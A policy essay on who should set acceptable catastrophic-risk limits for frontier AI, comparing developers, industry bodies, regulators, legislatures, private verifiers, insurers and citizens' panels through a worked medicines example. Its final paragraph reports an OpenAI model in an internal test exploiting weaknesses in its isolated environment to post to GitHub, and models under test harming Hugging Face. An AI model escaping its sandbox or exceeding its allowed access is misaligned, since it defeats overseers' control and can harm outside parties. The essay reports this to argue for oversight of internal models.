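Britain has a respected testing body, the AI Security Institute, but no law on frontier AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements. The first is "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds". Later ones include the lack of independent verification, safety evidence before release, and any power to halt a deployment.

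The committee of MPs concluded that decisions about the risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". A year earlier, the taskforce on nuclear regulation had similarly recommended that the government define tolerable risk.

The first gap makes several of the others harder to close. A minister with the power to halt a deployment would need grounds for using it, and a company can't prepare proof of safety without knowing what it has to prove. At present the institute depends on voluntary cooperation, so when its assessment differs from a company's, the company decides whether to act.

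The government has not yet formally responded to the report. By convention it replies to select committees within two months, which would be mid-January 2027. Before the report, it held that existing regulators should regulate most AI at the point of use, and it repeated this to the House of Lords in September (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This works for a model that gives medical advice, because there is a medicines regulator, but it works badly for a model that helps a terrorist, because no regulator supervises that use.

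The AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that international principles should come before a British AI bill. There is no timetable for the bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 20 November the government had responded to a different committee's call for comprehensive legislation by again stressing the role of existing regulators.

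### International agreements without common limits

Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" at their November 2027 summit, during Britain's presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists its four principles: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and incidents, independent experts can check how developers manage the risks, and AI serves the public good. Burnham suggested that the independent experts might work inside the companies, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

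The principles don't include a common limit on risk or a way to choose one. Experts in two countries could therefore examine the same model, agree on its probability of causing a catastrophe, and still disagree about whether its developer was managing that risk. The AI Security Institute plans to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and these could be more specific.

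The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, also sets no common risk limits or deadlines. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate". OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

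Under both texts, developers would keep choosing the limit and would face no stated penalty for a lenient one. Neither text addresses the combined risk from all developers. Agreement on incident reports could still be a useful first step, because governments need comparable records to tell whether that risk is rising.

### Objections to a legal limit

A government that sets a limit now may choose a bad one and find it hard to change. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a study of how California should implement SB 53, that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting can leave society exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence first, with the state trusting companies to design their own risk management, making them disclose it, and developing the means to verify what they disclose.

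A legislature could reduce the risk of locking in a bad number by requiring an agency to set the limit and review it every year, rather than writing it into the statute. The FDA introduced and withdrew its heart-risk margins for diabetes drugs without a new act of Congress.

Evidence will also be less useful if companies describe their risks in incompatible terms. A state that isn't ready to choose a limit could still require each developer to publish the yearly probability it accepts for the catastrophes that SB 53 already defines. Legislators could then compare companies and notice when one became more lenient. The estimates would be rough, and companies would need protection from fines for honest revisions. Without it, they would have the same reason to stay vague as they do now.

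A harder objection is that no test can confirm that a model meets a very low limit, such as a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe. Such a legal limit would help only if the regulator also controlled the main assumptions in the risk estimate. The objection has little force for common failures such as wrong drug doses.

The US administration opposes strict rules more generally. On 19 November, President Donald Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Earlier that month, he said he didn't mind guardrails if they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026).

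A limit on every model sold in the United States would also apply to Chinese developers selling there, so it need not put American companies at a disadvantage in their home market. But it could slow American companies' research and foreign sales while rivals abroad faced no such delay. The delay would depend on the limit and how long testing took, so this is a stronger argument against a strict limit or a slow process than against having any limit.

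National laws also have limited reach. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, and that open-weight models are difficult to control after release. Both are reasons to seek an international agreement, but waiting for one would leave Britain without a limit even for the companies it can regulate.

A company whose risk is just below a legal limit may see no reason to reduce it further, even if another safeguard would cost almost nothing. British safety law avoids this by requiring companies to take every reasonably practicable precaution even when their risk is below the limit. An AI law could do the same, but the regulator would then have to judge which precautions are reasonably practicable for each developer.

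## Who should make each part of the decision

Existing laws mostly leave developers to decide how much risk is acceptable, while a committee of British MPs and California's governor want public authorities to make more of that decision. Which approach is better depends partly on what makes anyone fit to decide how much danger other people should face.

### Five tests for a decision-maker

The people exposed to a risk should have consented to it. When a risk reaches beyond a model's users, requiring every person's consent is impractical, because a single refusal among millions would block every release. Elections and representative panels are imperfect substitutes for individual consent.

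A decision-maker also needs to understand the model and the people who might misuse it, and should not profit from a lenient answer. It has to act before the next model makes its decision obsolete. It should have to explain its mistakes publicly and lose something, such as an office, a licence or money, if the explanation is poor.

These requirements conflict, since the people who know a model best are usually the ones selling it. Setting a limit is mostly a value judgement, so consent and freedom from conflicts of interest matter most for that, while producing the evidence mainly takes knowledge. The ratings in the table are rough judgements.

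| Candidate | Consent | Knowledge | Freedom from conflict | Speed | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weak | Strong | Weak | Strong | Partial |
| Industry standards body | Weak | Strong | Weak | Partial | Weak |
| Specialist regulator | Partial | Partial | Strong unless captured | Partial | Strong |
| Legislature | Strong | Weak | Partial | Weak | Strong |
| Licensed private verifier | Weak | Strong | Partial | Strong | Partial |
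| Citizens' panel | Partial | Weak | Strong | Partial | Weak |
| Insurers and courts | Weak | Partial | Partial | Weak | Strong |

### Developers and the bodies they pay for

Developers have the best access to their models and can act within hours. President Donald Trump relied on this argument in September 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House pact on internal controls and independent audits. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and called the pact "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

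Norway's oil industry shows the weakness of this arrangement. The law there requires operators to write their own criteria for acceptable risk. *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities* (Abrahamsen and Aven, 2012) uses expected utility theory to argue that criteria set by operators will not generally serve society. Suppose a precaution costs $5 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $10 billion oil spill by 1 in 1,000. It is worth $10 million a year to society but only $2 million to an operator that would pay a fifth of the damage, so an operator that calculated correctly would still leave it out. *A practical approach to the use of risk acceptance criteria*, a report for Norway's offshore regulator, Havtil, compares four ways of handling these criteria, including stricter legal requirements.

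An industry body could pool the companies' knowledge while remaining somewhat independent of each company. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed one in July 2026, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

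In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a new body that would choose the benchmarks for deciding which models count as "frontier". Developers would at first share those models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body could also coordinate a slowdown.

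Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks preferred it to direct federal regulation, according to Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026). Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis hoped to have the body working by the end of the year. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration considered such a regulator, but a draft order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

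FINRA's record is the main argument against copying it. A former head of enforcement said its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none, although outside analysts found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. Kahn reported that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio objected to Hassabis's plan starting as voluntary and asked for a clear timetable for making it mandatory. Steele accepts that self-regulatory bodies could do part of the work but not all (*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, 2026).

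Hassabis did not propose an acceptable failure rate. The body would have to choose pass marks for its tests, which would in effect be limits on failure. Its board, funded by the companies it was judging, would then be making a value judgement for the public.

Standards bodies in other fields have the same problem. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) calls it a "democratic deficit" and cites research on the body that writes American accounting rules, where industry groups submit 60 to 65 percent of the comments on drafts. Standards bodies can at least produce numbers quickly. A Chinese standard for generative AI requires a model to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden test questions and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. This limits both harmful answers and needless refusals, but a model that answers one forbidden question in 20 can pass, and the test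 questions may not resemble real ones.

### Regulators and legislatures

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate source of risk limits because much of the harm from AI would fall on people outside the company, and a regulator has better reasons than the company to protect them. Setting a limit in advance also prevents a company from seeing its risk estimate and then deciding it is acceptable. But a preset limit gives the company a stronger motive to produce a low estimate, so the regulator may need to make its own. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a federal agency for AI like the one for aviation, which would have the power from its first day to block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

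Regulators reach very different answers. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues found acceptable yearly probabilities ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion across industries and countries. Part of the disagreement is about how much worse one large accident is than many small ones, which engineers cannot settle. Dutch nuclear regulators divide the permitted probability by 100 whenever the number of deaths rises tenfold, while a rule based only on expected deaths would divide it by 10.

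A regulator can also have a good limit but lose control of how companies apply it. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work. Boeing's analysts had rated a malfunction of new flight-control software in normal flight as "major", two classes below "catastrophic". The aviation limits allow a "major" failure to be 10,000 times more probable than a "catastrophic" one. Hadfield and Clark blame underfunded oversight, which government inspectors had criticised repeatedly before the crashes.

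Legislatures have the best claim to public consent, because voters can remove their members, but they are slow and seldom have technical knowledge. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September that events had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete, and that consensus was "elusive". When legislators write a precise rule, it can stop working as intended. The Delaney clause on carcinogens in food became stricter whenever chemists improved their instruments, without a vote in Congress. Legislatures are therefore better at choosing which harms are tolerable than at specifying a test.

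### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a market for regulation. The government would set the outcomes it wants and license several private regulators that can show they achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one and could switch to another. The government would audit the results and withdraw the licences of regulators that failed.

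Their best argument is that testing AI takes expensive new technology, which governments are bad at inventing. Private regulators could raise capital, hire engineers at market wages and work in many countries, while each country kept its own standards. Fathom's *The Cognitive Revolution Podcast* describes California's SB 813, as introduced, as a version of the idea that also protected certified companies from liability. That protection would encourage companies to take part, but it would weaken the courts as a check when a verifier made a mistake.

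Hadfield and Clark apply their scheme to biological weapons. In their example, a group of experts would license testing companies that can give "high confidence" that an AI model does not help terrorists produce listed toxins. The experts would also decide what "high confidence" means. This gives the most important value judgement to a technical committee, although the scheme is meant to keep such judgements with elected governments.

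The government would also struggle to tell good regulators from bad ones by their results. Suppose one private regulator keeps the yearly chance of an attack at 1 in 10,000 and a careless one lets it rise to 1 in 1,000. Over ten years, the chance of seeing no attack is 99.9 percent with the first and 99.0 percent with the second. But for common failures such as wrong doses, an audit could reveal the difference within weeks.

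Credit rating agencies show the risk of letting companies pay for their own inspections. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and many that received the highest rating later collapsed. Hadfield and Clark point out that the agencies had no formal government oversight and that the law shielded them from liability for errors. They conclude that private regulators work only if the government is willing to regulate them.

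### Insurers and courts

An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a reason to inspect the companies it covers. Courts can make a developer pay for harm to people who never agreed to use its model. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center calls for "robust legal liability" along with regulation. Duball reported that OpenAI already faces a class action over the breach at Hugging Face.

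However, insurers cannot price AI risks until government sets clear liability standards, according to *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, a Fathom article by Hadfield and Andrew Freedman. Courts usually act only after someone has suffered harm, and a judgment is worth no more than the defendant can pay.

American nuclear power shows the limits of private insurance. In 1957, private insurers would cover only about $60 million per reactor accident. Congress added $500 million of government cover and capped the industry's liability at the total. Victims would have borne any loss above the cap unless Congress voted them more money. A pandemic that killed a million people would cause losses far beyond any AI company's assets, so the threat of a lawsuit would not make the company take the full harm into account.

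### What people say they will accept

Most polls on catastrophic AI risk measure how much people expect or fear it. In June 2023, Elsey and Moss, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, polled 2,503 American adults online. On average, respondents put the likelihood that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 26 percent. In an earlier survey that used a scale of words, about 66 percent of Americans had called extinction from AI "not at all likely". If those people all meant zero, the remaining third would have to put the likelihood at about 76 percent, on average, to produce an overall average of 26 percent. More plausibly, people answer differently when they have to give a number.

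The order of the questions may matter too. YouGov compared two polls on whether AI could end humanity. One asked about pausing AI research before it asked about extinction, while the other asked about the pause afterwards and listed AI with eight other possible causes of extinction. The Chinese survey on self-driving cars came closer to measuring acceptance, since its answers implied how safe the cars would have to be. But people are familiar with car crashes in a way that they aren't with AI catastrophes.

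People's answers about tiny probabilities also depend on whether the risk is stated per use or over a lifetime. In 1978, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein told some people that the chance of dying in a car accident was about 1 in 3.5 million per trip, and told others that it was about 1 percent over a lifetime of 40,000 trips, which is the same risk. Of those given the per-trip figure, 54 percent favoured a law requiring seat belts or air bags, compared with 78 percent of those given the lifetime figure. A government could therefore get public support for a lenient AI limit by asking about the risk per conversation.

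The wording of a risk also affects experts' judgments. In a study published in 2000, Slovic and colleagues asked psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient from a mental hospital. When the researchers said that similar patients had a 20 percent chance of becoming violent, 21 percent of the clinicians refused to discharge the patient. When they said that 20 of every 100 similar patients would become violent, 41 percent refused.

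A citizens' panel can reduce this problem because its members have time to see the same risk expressed in several units and notice when their judgments conflict. In the medicines example, the panel could compare 20 dangerous answers a day from the model with 40 from the pharmacists' line, and learn what happens to people who get no answer.

In 2017, the South Korean government asked a panel of 471 citizens whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors. At the outset, about 37 percent favoured finishing them, and many others were undecided. After a month of study that ended in a three-day meeting, 59.5 percent voted to finish them, and the government complied. The panel decided whether the country should have the reactors, but it did not set their safety limits.

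Panels have to be fairly large to represent the public. In 2019, two British citizens' juries, each with 18 members, weighed the accuracy of AI systems against their ability to explain decisions, and favoured accuracy in medical cases. If 60 percent of the public holds a view, a random jury of 18 has about a 13 percent chance of producing a majority against it. For a panel of 471, the chance is negligible. Even a large panel disbands after its vote, so nobody can hold its members to account, and whoever commissions it chooses the question and the expert witnesses. A panel should therefore advise a legislature rather than replace it.

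### How companies and politics move a limit

An independent regulator can gradually adopt the industry's view of what is acceptable, a process called regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain regulation that benefits them. One reason is that a company gains a lot from a looser limit, while each person exposed to the risk loses only a little.

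If the medicines regulator relaxed its limit from 1 in 10,000 conversations to 1 in 5,000, the smallest test would shrink from 30,000 conversations to 15,000, and the service could give up to 20 more dangerous answers a day. The company would send experts to every hearing on the change, but users do not know which of them would receive those answers.

Bargaining can change a limit without any new evidence. Suppose the regulator proposes 1 in 100,000, the company proposes 1 in 1,000, and they settle on the geometric midpoint, 1 in 10,000. If the company had opened with 1 in 100, the same compromise would have produced about 1 in 3,000. A regulator can protect itself by publishing the reasons for its figure before negotiating and changing the figure only if one of those reasons proves wrong.

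People who move between companies and regulators bring useful knowledge, but they also bring loyalties and company shares. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests requiring private regulators' staff to sell their holdings, keeping recent industry employees off boards, and capping the share of staff with industry experience. Banning former industry employees completely would exclude many of the best evaluators. Kahn reported that the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead the federal AI testing centre because he had once worked for Anthropic, and that the next director resigned after about three months. A more sensible rule would let former employees design tests but not vote on limits.

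Governments also loosen limits to compete with one another. If two countries take turns making their limit twice as lenient as the other's, the permitted risk is 64 times as high after six turns. A large country can resist by applying its limit to every model sold there, including foreign ones. Kahn notes that many countries rely on the FDA's decisions about drugs, so a strict American standard for AI might spread in the same way. It would not cover a model that a foreign government built for its own military.

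Fear of blame pushes regulators towards strictness, but it doesn't cancel out the industry's influence. Lobbying is likely to matter most in years without accidents, and fear of blame after an accident, so the limit may swing between too lenient and too strict. For instance, the FDA adopted its heart-risk margins after a scare. A regulator could make such swings less likely by publishing yearly estimates of the harm from unsafe releases and from needless delays.

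### Dividing up the opening decision

The experts who answered the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. However, only 166 of the 379 people invited responded, and it is easier to agree that a decision should be shared than to settle how to share it. The table shows one way to divide the medicines committee's choices.

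| Part of the decision | Who makes it | Result in the medicines example |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable harm and burden of proof | Legislature, advised by a citizens' panel | At most half as many dangerous doses per question as the pharmacists' line; the developer must prove it |
| Failure definition, exposure unit, limit and error rates | Regulator | 1 in 10,000 conversations, with a 5% significance level |
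| Evidence | Developer | 63,000 test conversations with no more than two dangerous doses |
| Checking | Verifier assigned by the regulator | Fresh questions and a test of the graders |
| Changes to the limit | Regulator, within the law | Public reasons and an estimate of the added harm |

The legislature's rule refers to a service people already know, and voters can understand it without statistics. The regulator measures the pharmacists' rate at 2 dangerous doses in 10,000 calls and halves it to get a limit of 1 in 10,000. It should then fix that number, or the limit would loosen whenever the pharmacists got worse. The legislature also has to decide whether to cap the rate or the yearly total, which is 7,300 dangerous answers at current use. If use doubles, keeping that total means lowering the limit to 1 in 20,000.

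The regulator chooses the size of the test by weighing the risk of releasing an unsafe model against the risk of holding back a safe one, so it asks for more than the committee's original 30,000 conversations. The company pays for the test and can run a larger one if it thinks its model is safe but close to the limit.

The verifier writes the questions, so the company cannot train its model on them, and checks whether the graders notice dangerous answers. It can do this by hiding 100 answers already known to be dangerous among the transcripts. If the graders catch all of them, their miss rate is probably below 3 percent. Regrading 3,000 random conversations would take more work and would not be enough, because even if the verifier found no missed failures, the true rate of missed failures could be as high as 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit.

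Suppose the model gives three dangerous doses in the test. The company's best estimate of the failure rate is then about 1 in 21,000, less than half the limit, but the model fails because the company has the burden of proof. The company can repair the model and retest it with new questions, and the regulator counts the attempts. If the model passes, a named executive signs a statement that the tested version is the one on sale, so that courts have someone to question if it was not.

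The company may later ask for a limit of 1 in 5,000 because a model that handles rare languages better cannot meet the existing limit. The regulator would have to publish the request, the evidence and the expected harm, which is up to 7,300 more dangerous answers a year at current use. It would weigh that against the harm to people who now get no answer in their own language. After a period for objections, it could loosen the limit for those languages only. The legislature would have to approve the new limit because it would be more lenient than the statute allows.

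In an emergency, the regulator should be able to tighten a limit at once, but the change should expire after, say, 90 days unless the regulator justifies it in the same way. Otherwise limits would be easier to tighten than to loosen, and an old scare could keep useful models off the market.

For a catastrophe such as a biological attack, the legislature would set the total yearly probability it will tolerate from all developers and decide how much extra weight to give large disasters. The regulator would divide that total among developers and would also have to choose the main assumptions in the risk estimate, because no test can confirm that the risk is below such a low limit. Developers would still supply the evidence about their models and safeguards.

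### Objections to dividing the decision

A regulator will find it hard to explain its decision publicly when the evidence could help an attacker. It can still publish the limit, the error rates and the verifier's conclusion while keeping the test questions and dangerous answers secret. When the reasoning relies on information from intelligence agencies, a small committee of legislators with security clearance could check it. The public would have to trust that committee but would at least know which limit it was applying.

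There may also be too few experts to staff a regulator, several verifiers and the companies' own safety teams. Many evaluators come from the industry. Hadfield and Clark note that the founder of METR, the group that reviewed Anthropic's risk report, previously worked at OpenAI. Dividing the decision reduces the shortage a little, since legislators and panel members do not need to know how to test a model. But the regulator needs some people who can recognise a bad risk estimate, and it would probably have to pay them far more than ordinary civil servants.

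With so many bodies involved, each could blame another after a failure. The regulator might say that the verifier missed the problem, while the verifier might say that the limit was too lenient. A written record of who chose each number would make it harder to shift blame. In the medicines example, investigators could compare the failure rate in real use with the limit. If the rate was within the limit and people still found the harm intolerable, the legislature or the regulator would be at fault, not the company.

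The most serious gap is that a gate before release doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally. Kahn reported that in one internal test, an OpenAI model spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in its isolated environment so that it could post a result on GitHub. Models under test also harmed Hugging Face. For internal models, the gate would have to come before the company gives them long tasks or any route to outside systems, and the exposure unit would be a task or an hour of unsupervised work instead of a customer's conversation. Companies would object that this slows their research, but if the rules applied only to released models, a company could avoid them by keeping its most dangerous model for internal use.
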